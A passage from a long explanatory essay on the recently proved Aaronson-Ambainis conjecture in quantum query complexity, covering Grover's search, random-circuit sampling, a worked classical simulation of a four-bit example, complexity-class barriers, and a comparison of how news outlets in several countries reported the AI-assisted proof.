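This difference matters so much because the problem, unlike factoring, doesn't turn easily into a series of yes-or-no questions. The answer to "Is there a solution?" is almost always yes, so a classical algorithm can give it without any queries. Asking for the first bit of *the* solution doesn't help either, because there are many solutions and the quantum algorithm will usually return a different one each time it runs.

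The theorem does apply to each bit of the output separately, so for most functions $f$, a classical algorithm can efficiently estimate the probability that any given bit of the quantum algorithm's output is 1. But knowing that each bit is 1 about half the time isn't enough to choose all the bits with the right correlations between them. Fixing the bits one at a time, and estimating the next one given those already chosen, isn't practical either. After a few dozen bits, the chance that the quantum algorithm produces exactly that beginning is smaller than the error in the estimates.

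Before Yamakawa and Zhandry's result, Aaronson had already shown a quantum advantage with a random oracle for problems with many valid outputs, as he recalls in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*. Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem is more striking because a classical computer can easily check a solution by looking up the $n$ strings and confirming that they form a codeword.

A defender of the stronger version of Domingos's claim could answer that the code gives this problem plenty of structure too. That seems right, since Yamakawa and Zhandry had to design the question with great care, and Aaronson concedes that the task is not especially useful. But their result shows that random *inputs* don't rule out exponential speedups. It might also lead to a demonstration on real hardware, with the oracle replaced by an ordinary program that imitates a random function. Aaronson expects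 that to require a fully error-corrected quantum computer, because the algorithm is at least as complicated as Shor's.

### Grover's search

Aaronson doesn't mention Grover's algorithm in his rebuttal, though it is the best-known speedup for inputs without any promise. Suppose exactly one of $N$ positions holds a 1. The algorithm begins with the same amplitude, $1/\sqrt{N}$, on every position. In each round, it makes one query, which reverses the sign of the amplitude on the position with the 1. It then replaces every amplitude $a$ with $2m - a$, where $m$ is the average amplitude.

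With four positions, one round is enough. The amplitudes start at 1/2 each. After the query they are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and their average is 1/4. The second step turns each 1/2 into

$$2 \cdot \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 = 0$$

and turns −1/2 into 1, so a measurement is certain to give the right position. A classical algorithm may need three queries. For large $N$, each round at first adds about $2/\sqrt{N}$ to the amplitude on the right position, which is why the algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ rounds.

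The theorem applies to the yes-or-no version of Grover's problem, "Does this string contain a 1?", but it rules out only superpolynomial speedups, and Grover's is quadratic. Grover's problem is also hard only on unusual strings. In a random string about half the bits are 1s, so a classical algorithm that reads bits one by one finds a 1 after two queries on average. The hard strings, which have one 1 or none, make up a fraction $(N+1)/2^N$ of all strings, and the theorem allows the classical algorithm to do badly on them.

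The more serious doubts about Grover's algorithm are practical. Aaronson wrote in 2022 that, because of the overhead of error correction, it would be a very long time, if ever, before a quadratic speedup was useful in practice. The physicist Xavier Waintal went further in a reply included in Aaronson's post *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*. Running Grover's algorithm requires a circuit that computes the oracle. Waintal argued that if the classical computer also has access to this circuit, the general advantage disappears, and that any remaining advantage appears only in astronomically long computations. As the post's title indicates, Aaronson didn't accept that the general advantage disappears.

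Waintal is really objecting to counting queries at all, so his objection also works against Domingos. If query counts are a poor guide to what happens on real machines, a theorem about them can't show that quantum supremacy is dead on those machines.

### Sampling experiments

When researchers say that someone has already achieved quantum supremacy, they mostly mean sampling experiments, which the theorem doesn't cover. The leading experiments use random *circuits*, which are easy to confuse with random oracles. A random circuit is a short list of operations that the experimenters choose at random and give to everyone, including their classical competitors, so nobody has to query it as they would an oracle.

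The evidence for supremacy in these experiments is statistical. If $p_C(x)$ is the probability that a perfect machine running the circuit $C$ would output the string $x$, the usual score for a machine with $n$ qubits is

$$\chi = 2^n\, \mathbb{E}[p_C(x)] - 1,$$

where the average is over the circuits and the strings that the real machine produced. Someone guessing strings at random would score 0, and a perfect machine would score about 1. Google's first experiment, in 2019, scored about 0.002. That is less surprising than it sounds. Each measurement had an error rate of around 4%, so even with perfect operations the machine would have read out all 53 qubits correctly only about once in nine runs. And yet across a very large number of samples, 0.002 is clearly different from zero.

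Hangleiter reviewed the state of these experiments in September 2026. Classical computers have since matched the 2019 experiment, and it seems they could also match a 56-qubit experiment from 2021 by the University of Science and Technology of China. He knows of no classical simulation of the later ones. Google has repeated its experiment with 70 qubits and the Chinese team with 83, both with lower error rates, and the company Quantinuum has gone from 56 qubits to 98. Classical methods have caught up with all the experiments that send photons through a network of beam splitters, except a recent one.

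Hangleiter concludes that quantum advantage, the term most researchers now prefer, is real. But when he informally asked other scientists in the field, fewer than half agreed. He suspects that many stopped paying attention after the simulation of the 2019 experiment.

He admits that the machines are noisy and can't simply keep growing without error correction. He also admits that checking the samples directly is so hard that experimenters estimate the score from smaller or simpler circuits. Quantinuum also ran its circuits backwards to see how often the machine returned to its starting state. He says the task itself is nearly useless.

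One way around the checking problem is to measure a few numbers instead of producing samples, as in a Google experiment Aaronson describes. The machine runs a circuit and its reverse with small disturbances added, then measures how much of one qubit's original state survives. Google says this value seems hard to compute classically for circuits of intermediate length. A second quantum computer could still confirm it.

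If anything overturns these claims, it will be better classical simulation. Amit Hagar based his case on classical simulation in July, arguing that the circuits today's noisy machines can run accurately are the ones classical algorithms can compress, for instance because they are shallow or only neighbouring qubits interact. Aaronson disputed his case in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. Hagar's argument is about the hardware of the last eight years, and whether it is right does not depend on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

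| Speedup | Type of problem | Type of input | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's factoring algorithm (exponential over known classical methods) | Search, with equivalent yes-or-no questions | A number that generates a repeating sequence | No, the sequence is far from random |
| Simulation of physics and chemistry (exponential over known general methods) | Calculating physical quantities | A short description of the system, usually with no oracle | No |
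| Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem (exponential in queries, proved) | Search | A random oracle | No, it is not a yes-or-no question |
| Grover's algorithm (quadratic in queries, proved) | Search or yes-or-no | Any string, with no promise | Yes, to the yes-or-no version, but it allows quadratic savings |
| Random circuit sampling (believed to be exponential) | Sampling | A public list of random operations, with no oracle | No |

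## How news outlets in several countries reported the proof

Journalists who covered the proof were mostly more careful than Domingos. Nearly all of them published before Aaronson had written anything, so they relied on PSI's description or someone's retelling of it. They left out conditions more often than they added false claims. The one plainly wrong headline appeared nine days after Aaronson's post, on an article that repeated several of his corrections.

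### From PSI's announcement to the news

The earliest report was probably *PSI* (2026), which appeared on the Dutch technology site WATTBA at 18:35 local time on 6 November. The full headline translates as "PSI: AI found proof of 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers". In late October, WATTBA had written about five proofs in quantum information theory that PSI had found with its AI system, all accepted by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. WATTBA described PSI as a company from Cambridge, Massachusetts, that started in September 2026 and wants to be a physics laboratory built on AI from the beginning.

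About four hours later, Swayne (2026) covered the result for The Quantum Insider, an American trade site, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. He used both Turturean's paper and PSI's announcement, and his article is the most precise of those published before Aaronson's post.

Business Insider then brought the story to a wider audience. In *Anthropic神秘模型“立功”，AI帮助攻克量子计算领域重大难题*, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026) dates the article to the morning of 7 November in Beijing, the evening of 6 November in New York. In *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想*, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Business Insider asked Anthropic for comment and got no answer.

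A third Chinese report, *Anthropic 未公开模型“立功”，AI 助力攻克量子计算重大猜想*, appeared on Huanqiu (环球网, 2026), the website of the newspaper Global Times. Huanqiu credits Business Insider as its source but seems to have worked from IT Home's version. The two headlines are almost the same, and both use the slightly jokey verb 立功 ("to perform a meritorious deed"). Chinese has no settled spelling for Turturean's name, but both outlets used 戴维·图尔图雷安, while Phoenix wrote 大卫·图尔图里安.

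In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) cites the site noworries.news as its source. In the Czech Republic, the technology site Root.cz carried *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, a short item that a reader, miho, submitted through a web form. It links directly to PSI's announcement. Antipov's Russian article for the site SecurityLab followed on 17 November and links to PSI, Aaronson's post and the exposition by Blanc and his co-authors.

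The wording of one assessment changed as news outlets repeated it. Blanc and his three co-authors wrote to PSI that the proof was "a huge result" and resolved "a decades-old conjecture", and PSI printed this with their names. IT Home attributed the assessment to "researchers who had previously studied this conjecture", who called the proof a "major result" on a problem that had existed for decades, though the same article dates the conjecture to 2008. Huanqiu dropped the quotation marks, called the result "important", and changed the decades to "many years", which fits the date better. Readers of Huanqiu's version can't tell that the assessment came from four people who had read the proof and had settled a special case of the conjecture in August.

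The table compares the reports in order of publication. Aaronson's post went online at 21:44 UTC on 8 November. The times for IT Home and Huanqiu are from copies on the Chinese portal Sina.

| Report | Timing relative to Aaronson's post | Credit in the headline | On checking | On what the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WATTBA, Netherlands | 52 hours before | AI, according to PSI | Lean accepted the proof and experts are reading it | Ordinary computers need at most polynomially more looks at the input, so large gains always need special structure |
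| Swayne, United States | 48 hours before | An "AI-assisted proof", with no names | Lean checked it and researchers reviewed it | A limit on data reads for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, not on total computing time |
| IT Home, China | 37 hours before | Anthropic's "mystery model" | Nothing | Some exponential speedups need special structure |
| Phoenix, China | 22 hours before | A laboratory, with an Anthropic model taking part | Lean accepted it, but independent review is still to come | A limit on reads of the input, which aren't the same as running time |
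| Huanqiu, China | 19 hours before | Anthropic's unreleased model | Nothing | Some exponential speedups need special structure |
| InternetUA, Ukraine | 8 hours before | AI | Lean accepted it and independent review is under way | Classical computers can estimate quantum answers without exponentially more computation |
| Antipov, Russia | 9 days after | A neural network | Lean, four mathematicians and Aaronson's opinion | A limit on queries for some yes-or-no questions; factoring and simulation are unaffected |
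| miho, Czech Republic | Unknown | "With the help of AI" | Lean accepted it, but there has been no standard review | Exponential speedups need mathematical structure |

Only Antipov cites Aaronson's post. Six of the other reports came out before it, and miho's is undated.

### Credit in the headlines

IT Home and Huanqiu put Anthropic's model first in their headlines and left out PSI, probably because their readers have heard of Anthropic, while PSI had been operating for about two months. Both articles explain that PSI built the research system, that Turturean led its development and that nobody has disclosed which model it used. The headlines are therefore stronger than the articles, although the second half of each describes AI as "helping" to crack the problem. Even Aaronson wrote that he didn't know how much the model had contributed and how much the software around it had.

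Phoenix drew on the same Business Insider story and wrote a more cautious headline: "Unreleased Anthropic model took part in research, laboratory says it proved important quantum computing conjecture in 3 days". Both parts of the headline match the article. Phoenix used a slightly different title for browsers and shared links, naming PSI and adding that the result still awaits independent review.

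Antipov credits the proof differently in three places. In the headline he credits a neural network alone, in the opening sentence he writes that AI "helped" to prove the conjecture, and several paragraphs later he writes that the mathematician David Turturean found the proof with the help of PSI's research system. The last version is close to that of Blanc and colleagues, who write that Turturean discovered the proof using PSI's system "in combination with a non-public Anthropic model".

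miho has perhaps the clearest account of who did what, for an unpaid contribution of five paragraphs. PSI's system produced the proof. Turturean developed the system, gave it the problem and then checked the results. miho is also the only one of these writers to mention the central idea of the proof, a new combinatorial inequality that depends on a special way of pairing up strings of bits, constructed with the help of determinants.

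Headlines about AI proofs that autumn followed no common rule for giving credit. Two weeks later, Anthropic's models solved the Riemann hypothesis, and the headline of the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited an Anthropic employee, "with the help of AI". IT Home and Huanqiu had credited an Anthropic model for work at another company.

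### Three days against eighteen years

Nearly every outlet repeated that the proof took three days. PSI wrote that its system had a complete proof "during the third day of the run", which Huanqiu changed to "only three days". In their headlines, InternetUA and Antipov compared the three days with how long the conjecture had been open. InternetUA correctly gave this as 18 years. Antipov rounded it up to 20, although the subheading below says nobody had been able to solve the problem since 2008.

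The figure is accurate, but the comparison is unfair on both sides. The three days exclude the time spent building the research system, the system's two later improvements to the result, and the weeks specialists spent reading the proof before PSI announced it. They also don't measure the total work done during the run, because PSI used several instances of the model and did not say in its announcement how many. The 18 years are the age of the problem, which nobody worked on continuously. Some of the people who worked on it or on related questions produced ideas that the AI system then used.

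PSI credits Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others, with ideas behind the proof. miho names the same three, and Swayne mentions that the paper builds on a series of earlier results. IT Home, Phoenix, Huanqiu and InternetUA name none of the three, although Phoenix and InternetUA mention the special case that Blanc and his co-authors had proved. Leaving out the earlier work makes the story more exciting but less accurate, because it suggests that a machine succeeded where people had made no progress.

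### Conditions that went missing

The theorem is about the number of queries needed to answer yes-or-no questions, and it holds for most inputs. A report that leaves out any of these limits makes the result sound broader than it is, and PSI is partly responsible for this.

PSI opens its announcement with a section for general readers, where it writes that nobody knew whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster on random inputs. As stated, that's wrong, because Yamakawa and Zhandry had shown in 2022 that they can be, in queries, when the task is to find something. PSI mentions that the theorem is about yes-or-no questions and queries only further down, under the heading "More on the mathematics", where it calls queries "looks". A journalist who stopped before that section would have come away with a claim that the theorem doesn't support.

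Swayne explains queries by asking readers to imagine a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. He warns that the theorem doesn't mean ordinary computers can efficiently reproduce everything quantum computers do, and that it sets no general limit on total computing time or on the commercial value of quantum machines.

Swayne goes slightly too far when he says the proof has a "practical implication", namely that it gives research a clearer direction towards problems with helpful structure. Researchers had been looking for such problems since the 1990s, and most already believed the conjecture. He does concede that the theorem can't establish which applications will be useful.

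Phoenix makes the same distinction: the number of times an algorithm reads its input can't simply be equated with a real device's total running time. It also keeps the caveat that the result is limited to yes-or-no problems and to most random inputs. Phoenix attributes this passage to PSI and elsewhere cites the notes PSI published with its code, so someone there seems to have read the original documents and not just translated Business Insider. That would also explain why the article is so much better than the other two Chinese ones.

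WATTBA explains well how looks are counted and adds its own example. If the number of classical steps doubles with every extra quantum step, 10 quantum steps correspond to just over a thousand classical ones and 20 to more than a million. If the classical number grows as the square of the quantum number, the figures are 100 and 400.

WATTBA is less reliable on the mathematics and the consequences. In its version of the conjecture, some position in the input has a noticeable influence as long as the outcome isn't the same for every input. That's too strong, because the outcome has to vary *appreciably*, a condition that both Antipov and miho include. WATTBA also writes that all known examples of enormous quantum gains involve a special regularity in the problem, where PSI had written "most", and concludes that large gains always require specially structured input. Yamakawa and Zhandry's search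 problem, whose input is entirely random, contradicts that conclusion.

IT Home and Huanqiu omit all three conditions. They say only that "some" exponential speedups depend on special patterns or structure in the problem. This is true, mostly because the claim is limited to "some" speedups, but it was already clear from Shor's algorithm. Both also say that the proof confirms a long-held belief that quantum computers don't have a large advantage in every situation. Beals and colleagues had already established this with their 1998 theorem on problems without a promise, ten years before Aaronson first stated the conjecture. miho reaches a similar conclusion, that quantum computers can't automatically bring exponential speedups for arbitrary problems, but it does specify that speed here means the number of accesses to the input.

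The most serious error in the body of any of these articles is InternetUA's claim that a classical computer can estimate a quantum computer's answers on random inputs without an exponential increase in "computations". The theorem rules out an exponential increase only in queries, and the classical algorithm may still need an enormous amount of computing between them. InternetUA's version would be a far stronger theorem, which nobody has proved. The mistake is easy to make because people ordinarily take fewer steps to mean a faster computer, and only someone familiar with the black-box model would think to ask which steps are being counted.

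### What the reports said about checking

The reports differ widely in how certain they sound, and the most certain ones give the least evidence. IT Home and Huanqiu treat the conjecture as proved, but apart from the anonymous praise, they don't mention Lean or anyone who had read the proof. They were right, but their readers had only PSI's claim to rely on.

Phoenix writes "if the proof holds" and reports that Lean had accepted the final version. It also consulted State of Proof, an independent site that tracks such results. State of Proof had said that PSI's published records gave reviewers material to examine, but that it hadn't yet repeated the computer check itself. No other report in the table cites anyone unconnected to PSI who had looked into the Lean check.

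Several outlets, following PSI's announcement, reported that Blanc and his co-authors were still reading the proof. That information went out of date almost at once. A copy of the exposition on Blanc's website is dated 7 November, so the four had probably finished a version of their shorter account by the time Phoenix and InternetUA reported that they were preparing it.

InternetUA also reports that the mathematician Jim Halverson carried out an additional check and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version in Lean. It gives neither person's affiliation, and because the paragraph is about outside scrutiny, both sound like independent referees. But according to Aaronson, Halverson led PSI's effort with Turturean. His check may have been thorough, but a company's check of its own work is a different kind of evidence from an independent one, and InternetUA's readers couldn't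 tell from the article which this was.

### SecurityLab's headline and Aaronson's corrections

Antipov had more material than anyone who wrote in the first two days, and most of his article uses it. He describes the classical algorithm that reads the most influential bits first. He explains that mathematicians are comparing numbers of queries, not running times on a real processor, and calls this distinction the main subtlety. Unlike the other reports, his article also notes that specialists still have to make sure the statement checked in Lean is the same as the original conjecture.

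Nothing in Antipov's article supports its headline, that a neural network has "destroyed the myth of the omnipotence of quantum computers". He doesn't describe anyone who believed quantum computers were omnipotent. He writes that mathematicians had suspected all along that colossal speedups need some hidden order in the data, and that the proof showed they were right.

One could defend the headline on the grounds that many non-experts do believe the myth that a quantum computer would speed up everything, which Aaronson has disputed for years in the line at the top of his blog. But Grover's problem, which allows only a quadratic speedup, is enough to refute that myth without the new proof. A reader who sees only the headline will also conclude that quantum computers have just lost a capability, although the theorem ruled out nothing that Aaronson or most of his colleagues expected them to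 do.

Antipov includes Aaronson's corrections in the article itself. He reports Aaronson's warning that the discovery doesn't mean the end of quantum computing, that Shor's algorithm is as powerful as before, and that quantum processors can still simulate molecules, chemical reactions and physical processes. He also says that the result applies only to certain yes-or-no questions. In places he softens what Aaronson said. For example, Aaronson had admitted that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but Antipov writes that Aaronson hasn't yet worked out all the details.

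Antipov left out the correction about search problems, for which Aaronson had cited Yamakawa and Zhandry's result. Without that example, his readers can easily take "yes or no" for a technicality and still believe that random data rules out all large speedups. Antipov also doesn't mention Domingos, so readers won't learn that Aaronson was answering a specific claim about quantum supremacy.

A single article is weak evidence of how far the corrections spread. News sites had mostly stopped covering the story before Aaronson posted, and a journalist who had covered it on 6 or 7 November had little reason to return to it because of a blog post. The better reports probably limited the damage, because they had already drawn on the mathematical part of PSI's announcement, which contains the same restrictions in a drier form.

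### Large outlets and Latvia

Business Insider seems to have been the only large international outlet to cover the proof. In its 21 November report on the Riemann hypothesis, the Associated Press counted only one earlier case in recent months of an AI company or its associates announcing the solution to a famous problem. This was presumably the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. IT Home had mentioned in its article that OpenAI announced a solution to that problem in September.

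By 21 November, AI systems had also settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To reach its total of two, the Associated Press must have counted only problems that the general public might have heard of. Theoretical computer scientists considered these three among the central questions of their field, but none is easy to describe in a sentence, and editors had many AI results to choose from that autumn.

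Latvian news media don't seem to have covered the proof either, even though Ambainis works in Latvia. He doesn't appear to have commented on it publicly.

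## What the theorem says about speed

InternetUA mistakenly reported fewer queries as fewer computations. The two are easy to confuse because computer scientists use "speedup" for savings of both kinds. The theorem limits only the number of queries and leaves open how long the classical algorithm has to compute between them.

A classical algorithm that makes few queries can still take a long time to run. For an extreme example, suppose a quantum algorithm ignores the random oracle and uses Shor's method to decide whether some 2,000-digit number has a factor below a given limit. It makes no queries, so $T = 0$, and its probability of outputting "yes" is the same for every oracle. A classical algorithm can match it without queries by outputting that probability. But it first has to compute the probability, and nobody knows a fast classical way to do that.

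### Why the simulation stops

The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. To turn this into a theorem, Aaronson and Ambainis had to specify how close to constant the polynomial must be and show that the algorithm reaches that point after reading few bits.

The user chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability of "yes", and $\delta$, the fraction of inputs on which the error may be larger. (The literature also uses $\varepsilon$ for the variance, as the statement of the conjecture did.) The algorithm reads bits until the polynomial's variance over all settings of the unread bits is at most $\varepsilon^2\delta/2$, then outputs the polynomial's average over those settings.

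This threshold comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with variance $V$ lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its average with probability at most $V/\varepsilon^2$. When $V = \varepsilon^2\delta/2$, this bound is $\delta/2$. Bad estimates therefore account for at most half of the permitted failures, which leaves the other half for inputs on which the procedure runs too long.

The procedure usually stops soon, because the total influence of the unread bits starts at $2T$ or less, can never be negative, and falls with each query, on average, by the influence of the bit just read. The influence of each other unread bit stays the same when averaged over the two possible answers.

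As long as the variance is above the threshold, the theorem guarantees that the bit's influence is at least some fixed amount $w$. The total starts at $2T$ and falls by at least $w$ per query, so the average number of queries is at most $2T/w$.

Some answers make the unread bits matter more than before, so the procedure can take much longer than average on unlucky inputs. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. The algorithm can therefore give up after $4T/(\delta w)$ queries, and will do so on at most a fraction $\delta/2$ of inputs.

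If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 99% of all strings, a classical algorithm can answer it correctly on 98% of them with at most polynomially more queries.

### Four bits

The polynomial that PSI uses as its example,

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3,$$

is small enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. Its three variable terms involve different bits, so their variances add up: 0.0625 from the term with $x_4$, 0.0075 from the product and 0.0025 from the term with $x_3$, or 0.0725 in all.

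The algorithm first reads bit 4, the most influential. Suppose it finds a 1. (A 0 would change only the constant below, from 0.6 to 0.1.) Bits 1 and 2 are now tied for the largest influence, and the algorithm reads bit 1.

| Bits read so far | What remains | Variance | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.0725 | 0.30 |
| $x_4 = 1$ | $0.6 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
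| $x_4 = 1$, $x_1 = 0$ | $0.6 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| $x_4 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ | $0.6 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

After the first query, the algorithm could guess 0.7 if bit 4 was a 1 and 0.2 if it was a 0. That guess would be within 0.1 of the true value on seven inputs out of eight. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is just short of the required nine in ten, so the algorithm has to make another query.

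The last two rows show what "on average" means. If bit 1 is a 0, bit 2 stops mattering and the total falls to 0.01. If bit 1 is a 1, bit 2 matters more than before, the total stays at 0.05, and the variance rises. The two totals average 0.03, which is 0.05 minus bit 1's influence of 0.02, as expected. In other polynomials, the total can also rise. For $x_1x_2x_3$, it rises from 0.75 to 1 if the first bit read is a 1.

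With these settings the threshold for stopping is a variance of 0.0005, so the algorithm keeps querying until it has determined the value of $f$ exactly. That takes three queries if bit 1 is 0 and four if it is 1, which saves half a query on average compared with reading all four bits.

The theorem itself promises far less than this example delivers. Bit 4 has three billion times the guaranteed influence of $(0.0725/2)^7$, or about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. Part of the gap is the price of a tidy formula. Turturean also proved a sharper inequality,

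$$\operatorname{Inf}_i[p] \ge 0.0025\,\operatorname{Var}[p]^{5/2} / d^6,$$

which raises the guarantee to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, still more than four million times too low. The rest of the gap is there because the guarantee has to hold for every polynomial of that degree and variance, including ones that spread their influence over a huge number of bits.

### The explicit number of queries

The same guarantee gives a concrete limit on the number of classical queries. While the procedure is running, the variance is above $\varepsilon^2\delta/2$ and the degree is at most $2T$, so the exponent of 7 gives $w = (\varepsilon^2\delta/4T)^7$. The point at which the algorithm gives up is therefore

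$$\frac{4T}{\delta w} = (4T)^8\,\varepsilon^{-14}\,\delta^{-8}.$$

For a quantum algorithm with 10 queries, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, the bound is about $6.6 \times 10^{34}$ classical queries. Making that many queries at a billion a second would take about two billion billion years.

A classical algorithm can always read the entire input, so this limit is useful only if the input is longer than $6.6 \times 10^{34}$ bits. A random one-terabyte file has $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The formula does not rule out that a quantum algorithm could learn something from such a file in 10 queries that a classical algorithm can learn only by reading the whole file.

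The true number is surely much smaller. Turturean's sharper inequality lowers the bound to about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ queries, and two better constants he cites from earlier papers would lower it by a further factor of eight. He doesn't know the best possible exponents. The exponent on the variance is now 5/2 and can't go below 2, and he asks whether 2 can be reached.

The result is important because its limit on classical queries grows polynomially with the number of quantum queries. If the quantum algorithm makes 20 queries instead of 10, the limit goes up by a factor of $2^8 = 256$. In a bound that Andreas Defant, Mieczysław Mastyło and Antonio Pérez published in 2019, the guaranteed influence shrinks exponentially with the degree. Using that bound in the same procedure gives a limit of about $9 \times 10^{47}$ classical queries for $T = 10$, and going to $T = 20$ multiplies that by about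 $2 \times 10^{36}$. "No superpolynomial speedup" means that the limit grows polynomially. A quantum computer may still need far fewer queries than a classical one in any particular case.

Accuracy is expensive as well. To cut the share of bad inputs from 10% to 1%, the formula requires $10^8$ times as many queries, and to cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01 it requires $10^{14}$ times as many. In this respect an earlier result is still better for some algorithms. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, showed in August that a quantum algorithm with $T$ queries in $d$ parallel rounds needs at most

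$$2^{O(d^2)} \cdot \left(\frac{T\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(d)}$$

classical queries. If the number of rounds is fixed, this grows only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so it costs little to make bad inputs extremely rare. If the quantum algorithm makes its queries one after another, $d$ is as large as $T$ and the bound becomes useless.

### "Exponentially many random bits"

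These numbers are why Aaronson's summary refers to "exponentially many *random* bits". The theorem also holds for short inputs, but its explicit bound is vacuous for them.

Suppose positions in the oracle have addresses of $n$ bits, so that the oracle contains $2^n$ bits, and the quantum algorithm makes $n$ queries. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the classical algorithm needs to read at most $(4n)^8 \times 10^{22}$ bits. At $n = 100$ this limit is more than the length of the oracle, so the theorem offers no improvement over reading the whole oracle. The oracle is longer than the limit from $n = 147$ on. At $n = 300$ the classical algorithm needs at most about $4 \times 10^{46}$ of the oracle's roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ bits. An exponential eventually exceeds any fixed power, however large the constants, and complexity theorists are interested in what happens beyond that point.

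Turturean's proof for fair coins also settles the conjecture for coins that land on 1 with any other fixed probability, and for strings in which a fixed proportion of the bits are 1s. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) showed in September that these versions are equivalent to the one for fair coins. The proportion has to stay the same as the input grows, so the proof doesn't cover strings with a single 1, the hard case for Grover's search.

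### Bringing running time back in

Complexity classes such as P and BQP are about running time, so a theorem about queries implies nothing about them until someone accounts for the computation between queries. Aaronson and Ambainis did this in 2009 by asking what would make that computation easy.

The hard part of the simulation is computing averages, variances and influences over exponentially many possible inputs. A quantum computer's amplitudes are also sums over exponentially many possible computational paths. Computing sums like these is a counting problem. The class P<sup>#P</sup> contains everything a classical computer could do in polynomial time if it could count, in one step, the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A typical example of such counting is finding the number of ways to satisfy a list of logical constraints.

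Aaronson and Ambainis showed that such counts are enough to calculate the quantities in the simulation. The algorithm also has to search an exponentially long list of positions for an influential bit, but an efficient way to count would make this search efficient too. So if P = P<sup>#P</sup>, the classical algorithm, which makes polynomially many queries, also runs in polynomial time.

One more step is needed to get from "most oracles" to "most inputs". Here an algorithm has an ordinary input of $n$ bits in addition to the oracle. For each input, Aaronson and Ambainis ensure that the simulation fails on fewer than one in $n^3$ oracles. For a random oracle, the probability that the simulation fails on more than a fraction $1/n$ of the inputs of length $n$ is then less than $1/n^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all $n$, so with probability 1 such failures occur at only finitely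 many lengths. The algorithm can store the answers for those lengths in a table.

The result is that if P = P<sup>#P</sup>, then with a random oracle, classical computers can solve every problem in BQP in polynomial time on nearly all inputs. (Aaronson and Ambainis call the class of problems with such average-case algorithms AvgP. In their November exposition Blanc and colleagues prefer the name HeurP, because many researchers reserve AvgP for algorithms that may give up but never answer wrongly.)

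This is also a barrier, because anyone who proves that quantum computers with a random oracle can solve a problem that classical ones can't solve even on most inputs has also proved that P ≠ P<sup>#P</sup>. Most theorists believe that statement, since it follows from P ≠ NP, but they have no idea how to prove it. The barrier depended on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture until November and is now unconditional.

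The words "on most inputs" can't simply be dropped. To get all $2^n$ inputs right, the chance of failure $\delta$ would have to be below about $2^{-n}$, and at $\delta = 2^{-n}$ the factor $\delta^{-8}$ in Turturean's bound is $2^{8n}$. Aaronson and Ambainis noted in 2009 that they would need an "extremely strong variant" of their conjecture to cover every input.

### A higher barrier

In their August paper, Blanc and colleagues showed that a random-oracle separation would require proving something harder than P ≠ P<sup>#P</sup>. They replaced the influence of a bit with its query weight, which measures how heavily the quantum algorithm queries that bit. If we stop the algorithm just before a query and measure which position it is about to look up, we get position $i$ with some probability. The query weight of bit $i$ is that probability, added up over all the queries and averaged over random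 inputs.

They conjectured that whenever "yes" and "no" are both reasonably common answers, some bit has a large query weight. Their conjecture follows from the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so it is now a theorem too. It is enough for the simulation, because the classical algorithm can read bits with large query weight instead of influential bits.

Query weights are much easier to estimate than influences. Computing an influence seems to require counting, but a quantum computer can estimate query weights by running the algorithm and measuring. A classical computer that could efficiently simulate quantum computers could therefore also find the bits with high query weight, even if counting remained hard.

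So a weaker assumption, PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP, can replace P = P<sup>#P</sup>. BPP is the classical counterpart of BQP. It contains the problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The prefix "Promise" extends both classes to problems that come with a guarantee about the input. Researchers would now have to prove PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP to separate BQP from average-case classical computation with a random oracle. That would mean proving that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones even when neither has an oracle. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ P<sup>#P</sup>, but P ≠ P<sup>#P</sup> isn't known to imply PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP.

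The theorem is stated for promise problems because the proof needs a hardest problem in the class, one to which all the others reduce. PromiseBQP has such a problem, which is to decide whether a quantum circuit outputs 1 with high or low probability, when promised that it is one or the other. Nobody has found such a problem for BQP itself.

Theorists already knew the converse, that if BPP ≠ BQP in the ordinary world, the same is true with a random oracle. Charles Bennett and John Gill suggested in 1981 that random oracles always reflect the ordinary world, but others found counterexamples, starting in 1982. For BPP and BQP, the suggestion turns out to be nearly right. Blanc and colleagues also have an exact equivalence for the promise classes, but it requires a version of their conjecture in which making failures rarer raises the bound much less than it does in Turturean's version.

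### Is Fortnow and Rogers's question answered?

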